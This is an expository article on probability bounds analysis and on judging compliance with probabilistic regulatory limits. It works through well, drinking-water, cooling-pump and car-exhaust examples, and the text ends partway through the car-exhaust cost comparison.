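# Comply, violate or undecided: judging probability bounds against a regulatory limit

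## What does it mean for a probability bound to straddle a limit?

Probability bounds analysis is a way of calculating with probabilities that nobody knows exactly. When the evidence is too thin to support a single figure for the chance of some harm, the analyst reports the lowest and highest probabilities it allows. Engineers compute such bounds for structures, polluted land and buried waste. Somebody must then judge whether the system stays within the chance of harm that a regulator will accept. Because the judgment rests on two figures instead of one, the answer can be comply, violate or undecided.

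### The two numbers in a probabilistic rule

An ordinary limit sets one number, the *limit value*, which a quantity must not exceed. If drinking water may contain at most 10 micrograms of a substance per litre, a sample with 12 breaks the rule. A probabilistic limit allows the quantity to exceed the limit value sometimes, so it needs a second number to restrict how probable that is. The probability that the quantity exceeds the limit value is the *exceedance probability*, and the largest exceedance probability the rule allows is the *tolerated probability*.

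American law on the burial of nuclear waste sets both limit values and a tolerated probability of exceeding each one. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Containment requirements* (2006), the radioactive material that escapes from a repository over 10,000 years must have less than one chance in 10 of exceeding quantities calculated from a table, and less than one chance in 1,000 of exceeding ten times those quantities. The Code still carried this wording in February 2026.

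In everyday speech, "the limit" can mean either the limit value or the tolerated probability of exceeding it. This causes confusion because a regulator can tighten a rule by lowering either one. Lowering the limit value from 10 to 5 changes what counts as too much, while lowering the tolerated probability from 0.10 to 0.01 keeps the same limit value but requires greater certainty of staying below it. Structural engineers use the same two quantities, but their limit value is usually a minimum level of performance, and a design fails when it drops below that level. The failure probabilities they deal with typically lie between one in a thousand and one in a million, according to Schöbi and Sudret (2017), in *Structural reliability analysis for p-boxes using multi-level meta-models*.

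### Why a single probability may not be available

Risk analysts distinguish two sources of uncertainty. *Variability*, or aleatory uncertainty, comes from real differences between times, places or individuals, such as a river being higher in some months than in others or one steel beam being stronger than the next. *Lack of knowledge*, or epistemic uncertainty, arises, for example, when instruments are imprecise or when nobody can observe the quantity of interest. According to *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, further study can describe variability better but cannot remove it, whereas it can generally reduce lack of knowledge, at least in principle.

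A quantity that varies can still have a single exceedance probability. Suppose the concentration of a pollutant in a well rises and falls with the rain, and it has been measured precisely every day for many years. Tomorrow's value is still a matter of chance, but the share of days above the limit can serve as the exceedance probability. Now suppose there are only twenty readings, the instrument gives ranges instead of points, and several readings are recorded only as "below the detection level". Many distributions fit those data, each with its own exceedance probability, and the data are not enough to choose among them.

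The smallest probability that any of these distributions gives to an event is its *lower probability*, and the largest is its *upper probability*. Dubois and Guyonnet (2011) point out in *Risk-informed decision-making in the presence of epistemic uncertainty* that the upper probability of an event always equals one minus the lower probability of its opposite, so an event is certain exactly when its opposite is impossible. They also note that for somebody who knows nothing about an event the bounds are 0 and 1, which reflect that ignorance accurately but are not helpful.

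The range can be wide even when the analyst knows a good deal. Schöbi and Sudret illustrate their method with a quantity that follows a bell curve, with a mean between −0.5 and 0.5 and a standard deviation between 0.7 and 1.0. The bell curve represents the variability, and the two ranges represent the lack of knowledge. The standard formula gives the probability that this quantity exceeds 1.5 as about 0.2% with both parameters at their lowest and about 16% with both at their highest. The upper figure is more than seventy times the lower one, even though the shape of the distribution is known.

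Dubois and Guyonnet object that choosing one distribution from the set misrepresents the information, because a guess about an unknown then looks the same in the calculation as a measured frequency. Many Bayesians nevertheless reject interval probabilities and would use one distribution. Shafer (2016) recounts their argument in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*: rationality requires numerical beliefs that obey the probability calculus. In American waste law, a companion provision of the Code of Federal Regulations requires applicants to display the full range of the exceedance curves they have generated. Each curve gives, for every size of release, the probability of a larger one.

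### Mass, belief and plausibility

To derive probability bounds from thin evidence, analysts need a way to record what the evidence supports without adding to it. *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (1967), by the statistician A. P. Dempster, provided one. Dempster mapped each outcome of a random process to a set of possible values, instead of a single value as in ordinary probability theory, and showed that events then have an upper and a lower probability. He worked out the case in which the sets are intervals on a line in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Generated by a Random Closed Interval* (1968).

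Dempster's scheme assigns probability, or *mass*, to intervals rather than to single points as an ordinary discrete distribution does, and the masses add up to one. *Approximate Interval Method for Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation using Polynomial Chaos and Evidence Theory* (Terejanu, Singla and colleagues, 2011) describes the mass on a set as the weight of evidence that the truth is in that set, where the evidence can't be divided further among the set's members. A mass of 0.50 on the interval from 2 to 6 therefore supports the claim that the value is between 2 and 6, but has no bearing on whether 3 is more likely than 5.

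Take the well again, with a limit of 10 micrograms per litre, and suppose the evidence assigns mass 0.50 to [2, 6], 0.30 to [4, 9], 0.15 to [7, 12] and 0.05 to [11, 15]. The intervals are allowed to overlap. The masses might come from a computer simulation that draws the variable inputs at random and keeps the poorly known ones as ranges. Each run then produces an interval, and the mass of an interval is the proportion of runs that produced it. In other cases, the mass may be an expert's own probability that a statement such as "between 7 and 12" is correct. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but it helps to know where the masses came from when reading the result.

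How strongly does this evidence support the claim that the concentration is above 10? Shafer, who took over Dempster's mathematics in his doctoral dissertation and then in a book of 1976, gave the lower probability the name *belief*. Its counterpart is *plausibility*. If A is an event, E stands for an interval that carries mass and m(E) is that mass, then:

Bel(A) = the sum of m(E) over every E that lies wholly inside A

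Pl(A) = the sum of m(E) over every E that shares at least one value with A = 1 − Bel(not A)

Belief is thus the total evidence that implies the event, while plausibility also includes evidence that is merely consistent with it. The four intervals relate to the event "above 10" as follows.

| Interval | Mass | Position | Adds to belief | Adds to plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 6] | 0.50 | wholly below 10 | 0 | 0 |
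| [4, 9] | 0.30 | wholly below 10 | 0 | 0 |
| [7, 12] | 0.15 | on both sides of 10 | 0 | 0.15 |
| [11, 15] | 0.05 | wholly above 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Belief in exceedance is 0.05 and plausibility is 0.20. The plausibility also follows from the opposite event. The intervals wholly at or below 10 have a total mass of 0.80, so belief in "10 or less" is 0.80 and the plausibility of exceedance is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20.

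No tighter bounds are possible on this evidence. The exceedance probability is 0.05 if all the mass on [7, 12] belongs at 8, and 0.20 if it all belongs at 11. Dividing the mass between 8 and 11 can produce any value in that range, and every such division is consistent with the evidence. The gap of 0.15 between the bounds equals the mass on [7, 12], the only interval that crosses the limit. The other three intervals add nothing to the gap, however wide they are.

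Peter Walley, whose 1991 book set out a general theory of imprecise probabilities, interpreted such bounds as prices. Somebody with only the evidence in the table would pay up to 5 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if the concentration is above 10, and would not sell it for less than 20 cents. In ordinary subjective probability the two prices are equal, but Walley saw nothing irrational in a gap between them.

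### The probability box

Belief and plausibility bound the probability of one event. Engineers often want these bounds for every possible limit value at once, so they draw them as curves. A cumulative distribution curve F(x) gives the probability that the quantity is x or less. When nobody knows the true curve, a pair of curves can enclose it, one always at or below it and the other always at or above it. Williamson and Downs introduced such bounds in 1990, with algorithms for arithmetic on them. Ferson and colleagues call the pair a *probability box*, or *p-box*.

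With masses on intervals the two curves take only a moment to build. Write L(x) for the lower curve and U(x) for the upper one:

L(x) = the sum of the masses on all intervals whose upper end is at or below x

U(x) = the sum of the masses on all intervals whose lower end is at or below x

Moving each mass to the right end of its interval gives the lower curve, L, and moving each to the left end gives the upper curve, U. In the example, L is zero below 6, then jumps to 0.50 at 6, 0.80 at 9, 0.95 at 12 and 1 at 15. U jumps to the same values at 2, 4, 7 and 11. At the limit of 10, L is 0.80 and U is 0.95, so the probability of being at or below the limit is between 0.80 and 0.95.

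Exceedance is the complement, and the curves swap roles. As Troffaes, Miranda and Destercke (2011), in *On the Connection Between Probability Boxes and Possibility Measures*, define it, the upper probability of exceeding a value is one minus the lower curve. The lower probability is one minus the upper curve:

lower exceedance probability = 1 − U(10) = 1 − 0.95 = 0.05

upper exceedance probability = 1 − L(10) = 1 − 0.80 = 0.20

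These are the belief and the plausibility from the table. The p-box also gives the bounds for any other limit. For a limit of 8 they would be 0.05 and 0.50, and for a limit of 13 they would be 0 and 0.05.

Turning masses into a p-box can lose information. In an example from Ferson and colleagues, putting half the mass on [1, 3] and half on [2, 4] produces the same p-box as putting half on [1, 4] and half on [2, 3], but only the second pair supports the claim that the value lies between 2 and 3. This loss doesn't affect a rule about exceeding a limit, because applying the rule requires only the values of the two curves at that limit. Dubois and Guyonnet show that no information is lost when the lower ends of the intervals come in the same order as the upper ends. The well example meets this condition, with lower ends at 2, 4, 7 and 11 and corresponding upper ends at 6, 9, 12 and 15, so slicing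 its p-box horizontally at each jump recovers the original four intervals.

The reliability of the bounds depends on their inputs. Ferson and colleagues distinguish p-boxes that are sure to enclose the true distribution, provided that the inputs are themselves sure bounds, from p-boxes that carry a statistical guarantee, for example that 95% of p-boxes constructed the same way will enclose the true distribution. A p-box built from a range that an expert made up looks the same as one built from a calibrated instrument's range. If the true concentration in the well could reach 14 on days that the evidence assigns to [4, 9], the upper bound of 0.20 is too low.

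### Straddling

An interval of values can lie across the limit value, as [7, 12] does when the limit is 10. This makes the upper exceedance probability higher than the lower one, but it does not by itself put compliance in doubt. A regulator who tolerates an exceedance probability of 0.30 can accept every distribution that fits the evidence, since none of them gives more than 0.20.

If the tolerated probability is instead 0.10, the figure from the waste rule, the bounds straddle it, because the lower exceedance probability of 0.05 is acceptable and the upper one of 0.20 is not. Some of the distributions that fit the evidence satisfy the rule and others break it. The well complies if no more than a third of the mass on [7, 12] lies above 10. The evidence in the table doesn't determine that share, because it assigns the mass to the interval as a whole.

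The p-box shows the same result along its concentration axis. Tolerating an exceedance probability of up to 0.10 means requiring the 90th percentile of the concentration, the level it stays at or below with probability 0.90, to be no higher than the limit of 10. The upper curve reaches 0.90 at 7 and the lower curve at 12, so the 90th percentile lies between 7 and 12, a range that contains the limit.

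## How are the bounds turned into a verdict?

An analyst with two exceedance probabilities, a lower and an upper one, compares both with the tolerated probability. The verdict is:

- comply, if the upper exceedance probability is at or below the tolerated probability;
- violate, if the lower exceedance probability is above the tolerated probability;
- undecided otherwise, which means that the lower one is at or below the tolerated probability and the upper one is above it.

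Exactly one of these applies in every case, since the lower bound can't be larger than the upper.

### Why the decided verdicts hold

The upper exceedance probability is the largest that the evidence allows, so if it is acceptable, all the others are too, including the true one. Likewise, if the smallest exceedance probability is too high, every distribution the evidence allows breaks the rule.

For the well, whose exceedance probability lies between 0.05 and 0.20, three tolerated probabilities produce three different verdicts.

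| Tolerated probability | Lower bound, 0.05 | Upper bound, 0.20 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | at or below | at or below | comply |
| 0.10 | at or below | above | undecided |
| 0.02 | above | above | violate |

At a tolerated probability of 0.25, the well complies even if all of the 0.15 mass on [7, 12], the interval that crosses the limit, lies above 10. At 0.02, it violates even if all of that mass lies below 10, because the interval [11, 15] alone contributes 0.05. At 0.10, the verdict is undecided because the tolerated probability falls between the bounds of 0.05 and 0.20. The verdict is also undecided for any other tolerated probability from 0.05 up to, but not including, 0.20.

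Some rules require a probability strictly below a limit. The American waste rule requires "less than" one chance in 10, so a probability of exactly 0.10 violates it. Compliance therefore requires an upper bound strictly below 0.10, and a lower bound of exactly 0.10 is enough for a violation.

Computer scientists apply the same test to programs that make random choices. Such a program may have too many states for a computer to examine individually, so the checker merges similar states and keeps only the lowest and highest probability of each step between them. Fecher, Leucker and Wolf (2006), in *Don't Know in Probabilistic Systems*, judge a requirement on the merged model as true, false or "don't know". They prove that a true or false result in the merged model also holds in the detailed one. A "don't know" means that the merged model lacks the detail needed to decide. *Three valued abstraction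 for probabilistic systems* reports the same guarantee for true and false results, and also covers systems that run in continuous time.

This protection fails if the bounds are too narrow, because they can then produce a false "comply" or "violate". Bounds wider than the evidence warrants can only turn a decided case into an undecided one. Terejanu and colleagues ran into both problems when they tested a fast way of calculating intervals on a standard exercise, in which a quantity is unsafe above 1.7. The evidence produced 18 intervals. None lay wholly above 1.7, but three, with a total mass of 0.18, extended above it, so the probability of being unsafe was between 0 and 0.18. Ordinary interval arithmetic made many of the intervals much too wide. The fast method placed most of their lower ends slightly too high, which Terejanu and colleagues warn could overstate the lower bound on the probability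 of failure. Neither error moved an interval across 1.7 in this exercise, so all the methods gave the same bounds. With a different limit, the raised lower ends could have produced a false "violate".

Bounds that come from simulation also have sampling error. According to Schöbi and Sudret, the number of simulation runs needed to estimate a failure probability to within 10% is typically about 100 divided by that probability, or 100 million runs for a probability of one in a million. *RobTL* (2022), which presents a formal language for robustness requirements on computer-controlled physical systems, evaluates a comparison with a threshold as "unknown", rather than true or false, if the threshold lies inside the confidence interval of the simulated quantity, since different samples might have given a different answer. An engineer can treat a simulated probability bound the same way. If the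 estimate of the upper bound is 0.098 with a confidence interval from 0.090 to 0.106, it doesn't establish compliance with a limit of 0.10.

### Above the limit or below it

Many assessments report the probability of staying within the limit value rather than of exceeding it. The upper and lower bounds then swap roles, which makes it easy to pick the wrong one.

The well stays at or below 10 with a probability between 0.80 and 0.95. Tolerating an exceedance probability of 0.10 means requiring this probability to be at least 0.90. The well therefore complies if the *lower* bound is at least 0.90 and violates if the *upper* bound is less than 0.90. Neither is true, so the verdict is undecided, as before. But someone who had learned to check compliance with the upper bound would see that 0.95 is more than 0.90 and wrongly pass the well.

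To establish compliance, the analyst needs the less favourable figure, which is the plausibility of exceeding the limit or the belief in staying below it. Dubois and Guyonnet warn about the optimistic figure, which is the belief in exceeding the limit or the plausibility of staying below it.

Fecher and colleagues avoid the problem by using only lower probabilities in the rule. The system complies if the lower probability of staying within the limit is at least one minus the tolerated probability, and it violates if the lower probability of exceeding the limit is above the tolerated probability. The well meets neither condition, because its lower probability of staying within the limit is 0.80, below the required 0.90, and its lower probability of exceeding the limit is 0.05, which is not above the tolerated 0.10.

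### A drinking-water assessment

Dubois and Guyonnet illustrate their method with a person who drinks water containing 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a chlorinated solvent. Toxicologists consider it a possible carcinogen for which every dose carries some risk. The calculation, which follows guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency, has two steps:

daily dose = (water drunk per day × concentration × days of exposure per year × years of exposure) ÷ (body weight × averaging time)

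excess cancer risk = daily dose × slope factor

The slope factor is the additional cancer risk per unit of daily dose. The limit is an excess cancer risk of 1 in 100,000, so the exceedance probability is the probability that the excess cancer risk is higher than that.

Body weight is fixed at 70 kilograms and the averaging time at 70 years. The other five inputs are uncertain.

| Input | Lowest | Most plausible | Highest | Form |
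|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration (micrograms per litre) | 5 | 10 | 20 | probability distribution |
| Exposure (years) | 10 | 30 | 50 | probability distribution |
| Water drunk (litres per day) | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | nested ranges |
| Exposure (days per year) | 200 | 250 | 350 | nested ranges |
| Slope factor (per milligram per kilogram per day) | 0.02 | 0.057 | 0.10 | nested ranges |

Dubois and Guyonnet assume there are enough data on the concentration and the years of exposure to justify a probability distribution for each. Information on the other three is poorer, so Dubois and Guyonnet represent each with a *fuzzy interval*, a stack of ranges that narrows from the full width at the bottom to the single most plausible value at the top.

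The program draws a concentration and a number of years at random. It then takes the ranges of the three poorly known inputs at one level of the stack and finds the smallest and largest cancer risk they allow. Suppose it draws 10 micrograms per litre and 30 years. At the bottom of the stack, where the ranges have their full width, the formula gives a risk between about 0.07 and 1.5 in 100,000. This interval crosses the limit, so it adds to the plausibility of staying below the limit but not to the belief. Halfway up the stack, the same draw gives a risk between about 0.2 and 0.8 in 100,000. This interval lies wholly below the limit, so it adds to both. With 100 random draws and ten levels, the calculation yields 1,000 intervals.

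The belief that the risk is below the limit was 62% and the plausibility was 100%, so the probability of exceeding it is between 0 and 38%. With only 100 random draws, the second digit of the 62% probably means little.

For comparison, Dubois and Guyonnet ran an ordinary Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each input at random from a single distribution. They replaced the three stacks of ranges with triangular distributions of the same shape and treated all the inputs as independent. This gave a single probability of 95% for being below the limit, and so 5% for exceeding it.

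The paper does not set a tolerated probability of exceeding the limit, so there is no official verdict. If a regulator tolerated a probability of 0.10, a figure chosen only for illustration, the Monte Carlo result would mean compliance, but the bounds would leave the case undecided. The bounds would show compliance only if the regulator tolerated 0.38 or more. They could not show a violation at any tolerated probability, because the lower bound on the exceedance probability is zero.

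The Monte Carlo figure of 95% depends on the exact shape of the distributions and on the inputs being independent, neither of which is established by the evidence. Helton, Brooks and Darby (2019), in *Evidence Theory Representations for Loss of Assured Safety*, point out that a distribution on an interval assigns a probability to every part of it, however small. They consider such a distribution an extreme overstatement when all that is known is that a value is equally likely to lie in either of two adjoining intervals. Because the simulation treats the inputs as independent, it rarely combines high water consumption with a high slope factor and many days of exposure. This narrows the spread of the result, and Dubois and Guyonnet observe that the spread shrinks further as more poorly known inputs are treated this way.

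The 95% figure lies within the bounds, so they don't show it to be wrong. Dubois and Guyonnet concede that decision makers will find one figure more appealing than two, and they combine the bounds into a single "confidence index" for cases where nobody can collect more data. But at a tolerated probability of 0.10, guesses about the three poorly known inputs would change the verdict from undecided to comply.

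### When independence decides the case

Independence can have a much larger effect than in the water assessment. Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps and overheats only if both fail in the same year. Each fails with a probability of 0.01, and the tolerated probability of overheating is 0.001. If the failures are independent, the probability that both pumps fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. This is a tenth of the tolerated probability, so the plant complies.

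Suppose now that the engineers know the two failure probabilities but not whether the failures are connected. The pumps may share a power supply, or stand in a basement where one flood would stop both. In the worst case, each fails only when the other does, and the probability of overheating is 0.01. In the best case they never fail in the same year, and it is 0. In general, for two events A and B:

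lower probability of both = the larger of 0 and P(A) + P(B) − 1

upper probability of both = the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

The limit of 0.001 lies between the bounds of 0 and 0.01, so the verdict on the plant is undecided. The pumps and the data about them are the same as before, and the only change is that we no longer assume independence.

The engineers can still show that the plant complies without proving full independence. The probability that both pumps fail is 0.01 times the probability that the second fails in a year when the first does. The plant therefore complies if this conditional probability is at most 0.1, ten times its value under independence. Evidence that the pumps have separate power supplies and stand on different floors might be enough to support that bound.

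Assuming independence can also produce a verdict of violation. If the plant needed both pumps, so that one failure would overheat it, the probability of overheating would be 0.0199 under independence and anywhere between 0.01 and 0.02 without that assumption. If the tolerated probability is 0.015, then 0.0199 is a violation, but the range leaves the case undecided.

Published calculations often contain such assumptions. Schöbi and Sudret treat their input variables as independent throughout, for simplicity. Dubois and Guyonnet describe two ways of combining poorly known inputs. The method they used for the drinking water takes all the ranges at the same level of the stack, which amounts to treating the sources of information as totally dependent. The other picks a level for each input separately and treats the sources as independent. They report that earlier work found very similar results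 with both, so the choice may have mattered little for the water. For the pumps, the choice changes the upper bound by a factor of 100.

### Several limits at once

A rule often contains more than one limit. The American waste rule, for instance, has two, and a repository that violates either limit violates the rule. If it complies with one and is undecided on the other, the overall verdict is undecided.

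The logician Stephen Kleene's rules for combining statements that can be true, false or undetermined also apply to verdicts. The verdicts rank from worst to best as violate, undecided, comply. If a system must meet every limit, the overall verdict is the worst of the separate verdicts; if meeting any one limit is enough, it is the best. Fecher and colleagues use the same ranking for their three values, and RobTL has similar tables for compound statements that involve its "unknown" value.

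Kleene's rules are simple to apply because they need only the separate verdicts. But they ignore any connection between the quantities behind those verdicts, so the combined verdict can be undecided even when the evidence settles the matter. For example, the statement "the well complies or it doesn't" is certainly true, but if the verdict on the well is undecided, both halves of the statement are undetermined, and Kleene's rules make the whole statement undetermined too.

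Such connections occur in practice. Suppose a plume of pollution reaches exactly one of two wells on 11% of days and puts that well over its limit, and neither well exceeds its limit at other times. The two exceedance probabilities then add up to 0.11. Suppose also that the readings at the wells only place each exceedance probability between 0.02 and 0.08, and that the tolerated probability is 0.05 for each well. Both wells are undecided, so the site is undecided by Kleene's rules. But if both wells complied, their exceedance probabilities would add up to at most 0.10. At least one well must therefore be in violation, and so must the site, although we can't tell which well it is.

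Tightening the bounds on each well separately still leaves both wells undecided. Neither probability can be more than 0.08, so the other must be at least 0.11 − 0.08 = 0.03, which raises both lower bounds from 0.02 to 0.03. Fecher and colleagues make the same kind of correction in their models, where the probabilities of all the steps out of a state add up to one. If there are two steps and the first has a probability of at least 1/2, the second can have at most 1/2, so the program lowers its upper bound to 1/2.

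The analyst can lose information even earlier, by replacing a set of distributions with separate bounds. In one example from Fecher and colleagues, a system has four possible outcomes and two possible distributions over them.

| Outcome | First distribution | Second distribution | Bounds kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| v1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| w | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
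| v2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.4 |

The requirement is that u or w occur with probability at most 0.6. The first distribution gives exactly 0.6 and the second gives 0.4, so the system complies. Someone with only the bounds must also allow for a distribution with 0.4 on u and 0.3 on w, for a total of 0.7. Neither original distribution has that combination, but the bounds permit it, so the verdict becomes undecided.

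The remedy is to judge the whole requirement at once. The system complies if every combination of probabilities that the evidence allows meets all the limits, and it violates if none does. For the two wells, no combination meets both limits, so this test finds the violation that Kleene's rules missed, but it requires the analyst to keep more information. Fecher and colleagues accept the loss of precision because storing every distribution would use up the memory that merging the states was meant to save. Most engineering problems have fewer limits than such a program has states, so it seems worth checking them for a known sum or a shared cause before combining the verdicts. Kleene's rules can turn a decided case into an undecided one, but never "comply" into "violate" or the reverse.

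### What new evidence can change

Suppose a laboratory analyses the water again and finds that the true concentration on the days assigned to [7, 12] was between 7 and 9. The mass of 0.15 then lies below the limit, and both bounds on the exceedance probability become 0.05. The verdict at a tolerated probability of 0.10 changes from undecided to comply, while the verdicts at 0.25 and 0.02 do not change.

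The decided verdicts had to stay the same, because the new finding only removed distributions from the set that the old evidence allowed. Removing distributions can't lower the lower bound or raise the upper bound. If every distribution in the old set complied, so does every distribution in the smaller set. Fecher and colleagues prove an equivalent result for programs, where adding detail to a model can settle a "don't know" but leaves every true or false result unchanged. Evidence that only narrows the bounds is therefore no help in judging a case that already has a decided verdict.

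Evidence that contradicts the old bounds can reverse a verdict. Suppose an inspector discovers that the instrument read too low on the days assigned to [4, 9], when the true concentration was between 11 and 14. A mass of 0.30 moves from wholly below the limit to wholly above it, which raises the lower exceedance probability from 0.05 to 0.35 and the upper one from 0.20 to 0.50. At a tolerated probability of 0.25, the verdict changes directly from comply to violate. The earlier proof of compliance didn't apply to the new distributions because they were not in the old set.

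Statistical bounds can turn out to be wrong even when all the instruments work. A method that encloses the true distribution in 95% of cases misses it in the other 5%, and in those cases a larger sample may give bounds that lie partly or wholly outside the old ones. A verdict of "comply" based on such bounds has the same limited guarantee as the bounds.

The bounds also depend on the analyst's assumptions. In the drinking-water assessment, the most plausible slope factor came from the US Environmental Protection Agency, and experts proposed the lowest and highest values. Dubois and Guyonnet note that examining the original experimental data might produce better ones. If the experts had put the highest slope factor above 0.10, the belief of 62% would have been lower. Body weight is fixed at 70 kilograms, but every calculated risk would be 1.4 times as high for a 50-kilogram person who drinks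 the same amount of this water. In the formula, cancer risk is proportional to dose. If that is wrong at low doses, all 1,000 intervals are wrong, and better data on the five uncertain inputs would narrow the bounds without correcting the error.

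## Can a decision rule settle an undecided case without new evidence?

The well in the running example exceeds its limit with a probability between 0.05 and 0.20, so it is undecided at a tolerated probability of 0.10. Its operator must still keep it open or close it, perhaps before anyone can take another sample. The operator can make that choice from the existing bounds by using a *decision rule*, which replaces the two bounds with a single probability and compares it with the tolerated probability.

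| Rule | Exceedance probability used | Decision at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.20 | close |
| Best case | 0.05 | keep open |
| Hurwicz's mixture, in equal parts | 0.125 | close |
| Uniform distribution inside each interval | 0.11 | close |

The worst-case rule uses the upper bound and the best-case rule the lower one. The mixture comes from the economist Leonid Hurwicz. Whoever makes the decision chooses an *optimism weight* w, a number from 0 to 1 that says how much the favourable bound counts:

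mixed probability = w × lower bound + (1 − w) × upper bound

For the well, this is 0.20 − 0.15w, so the operator keeps it open if w is at least 2/3. The last rule spreads the mass of each interval evenly along its length. Two-fifths of [7, 12] lies above the limit of 10, so that interval contributes 0.06 of its 0.15. Adding the 0.05 from [11, 15] gives 0.11.

Such a decision is weaker than a verdict, because evidence that only narrows the bounds can easily turn "close" into "keep open" but never reverses "comply" or "violate". Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, observes that the worst-case and best-case rules usually select a single option even when the decision maker knows nothing. He also describes rules that can keep several options, including one that keeps every option that is best under at least one of the allowed probabilities, so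 the list gets shorter as knowledge improves. Closing the well is right at 0.20 and keeping it open is right at 0.05, so this rule keeps both options and leaves the operator without a decision.

### The worst case and the best case

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed ranking options by their worst outcome. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler later extended this rule to sets of probabilities and derived it from axioms about rational choice. Troffaes compares it to a game against nature, in which nature picks the allowed distribution that is worst for the player. Groundwater conditions are not chosen to harm the decision maker, so the case for the rule has to rest on how much the decision maker minds a bad outcome.

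Dubois and Guyonnet object that the worst-case rule throws away all the information that points to a lower risk. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) shows the effect with two actions, one worth between 4.8 and 6.0 and the other between 4.7 and 950. The worst-case rule selects the first, giving up a possible gain of more than 900 to raise the guaranteed minimum by 0.1. Hurwicz's rule selects the second once the optimism weight exceeds about 0.0001.

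The worst-case rule can also select an option that is not the best at any single probability in the range. Troffaes gives an example with six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. The rule selects a bet that pays 2.35 whichever side comes up, but at every probability in the range, some other bet has an expected payoff of at least 2.40. This can't happen when the only options are to close the well or keep it open, because whenever the rule selects closing, closing is also the right decision at the upper bound. It can happen when there is a third option, such as a second test.

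The best-case rule has fewer defenders. Troffaes names Satia and Lave among those who have considered it. Dubois and Guyonnet think it is unacceptable as the sole guide to environmental and health risks, because the public is averse to such risks.

### Hurwicz's mixture

Hurwicz proposed his rule in 1951. Its weight is easy to misread because some works apply it to the unfavourable end. In *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, Denœux (2018) calls it a pessimism index, so his 0.3 corresponds to an optimism weight of 0.7.

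The rule takes a weighted average because the scale on which people measure how good an outcome is has no natural unit or zero point, much like a temperature scale. Niwitpong, Nguyen and colleagues (2008), in *Hypothesis Testing with Interval Data*, turn this into a derivation. Suppose an option is worth either a low or a high amount, and the decision maker wants one value that is just as good as this uncertain pair. Let w be that value when the two amounts are 0 and 1. Any other pair results from stretching the scale by the difference between high and low and then shifting it by the low amount. A mere change of scale should not affect the decision, so the single value has to stretch and shift in the same way:

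single value = low + w × (high − low) = w × high + (1 − w) × low

The derivation starts from two amounts, so it doesn't explain why the values between the ends of an interval should have no influence. Arrow and Hurwicz (2011), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, supply a reason, in a text that goes back to a discussion paper of 1951. They set out conditions for a choice by somebody who is completely ignorant of the state of the world, which Denœux summarises:

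- Removing options from the list does not change the ranking of the best ones that remain.
- Renaming the options or the states changes nothing.
- Merging two states in which every option has the same consequences changes nothing.
- If an option is among the best, so is any option that is at least as good in every state and better in one.

Together with some technical assumptions, these conditions imply that the choice depends only on each option's worst and best consequences. Denœux considers this a strong argument for Hurwicz's rule. But other rules, including the worst-case and best-case rules, also depend only on these two extremes. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) points out that the weight could also vary with the two values, or with their difference or ratio.

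The axioms don't fix the weight either. Denœux reports two ways of interpreting it. Strat treats the pessimism index as the decision maker's own probability that the unknown part will turn out badly. Jaffray asks her to compare an outcome about which she knows only the worst and best possibilities with a lottery between those two extremes. Her pessimism index for that pair is the chance of the worst outcome in the lottery that makes her indifferent between the two offers. Ma and colleagues instead calculate the index from the evidence, with more caution when the evidence is vaguer, but Denœux finds little justification for their formula. More usually, the decision maker specifies the weight, as in *Robust optimization with belief functions* (2023).

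### A distribution inside the interval

An analyst can avoid choosing a weight by assuming a probability distribution inside each interval. The usual choice is the uniform distribution, following Laplace's principle of giving possibilities equal probabilities when nothing favours one over another. Niwitpong and colleagues add that it has the highest entropy of all continuous distributions on the interval and is therefore the least informative by that measure. Philippe Smets's *pignistic transformation* does the same for evidence in general by dividing each mass equally among the possibilities it covers. *Decision Making with Partially Consonant Belief Functions* (2012) finds it ironic to bring back the ad hoc principle that belief functions were meant to avoid.

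Dividing probability equally among the possibilities gives different results depending on how one lists them. Denœux illustrates this with an investor who knows nothing about which of three economic scenarios will occur. One stock pays 49, 70 or 2 and another pays 22, 76 or 25. With equal probabilities the averages are 40.3 and 41, so the investor buys the second. Splitting the first scenario in two, according to whether there is life on Mars, leaves the payoffs unchanged but counts that scenario twice, so the averages become 42.5 and 36.25. The investor now buys the first stock, but would switch back to the second on learning that there is no life on Mars.

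Something similar can happen with the well. Suppose that on the days assigned to [7, 12], 840 micrograms of the pollutant dissolve in between 70 and 120 litres of water. The concentration is then between 7 and 12 micrograms per litre, as before, and exceeds 10 if the volume is below 84 litres. A uniform distribution over the volume puts 14/50 of the interval's probability above the limit, compared with 2/5 for a uniform distribution over the concentration. The exceedance probability falls from 0.11 to 0.092, so the well stays open, although the operator knows no more about the volume than about the concentration.

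Denœux cites a result by Wilson that, if the analyst may subdivide the possibilities in any way, equal division can put an expected value anywhere between its lower and upper bounds, the same range that the optimism weight covers. Denœux warns that users often overlook the choice of how to divide. Equal division may appeal to them because it seems to have no adjustable number.

### The car-exhaust test

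Niwitpong and colleagues compare these rules on exhaust inspections in the El Paso region of Texas, where the test is accurate to about 15 to 20%. In their interval version, with the limit for a pollutant scaled to 1, the true level can be up to 0.2 above or below the reading. A car is therefore within the limit if its reading is 0.8 or less, over the limit if its reading is above 1.2, and undecided otherwise.

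They derive the tolerated probability from costs. Retuning an exhaust system costs about $60. The state offered a $3,000 voucher to drivers on lower incomes who traded in an older, more polluting car, and Niwitpong and colleagues take this as the cost of leaving a polluting car on the road. If p is the probability that the car is over the limit, the expected costs are:

cost of passing the car = 3,000 × p

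cost of failing it = 60

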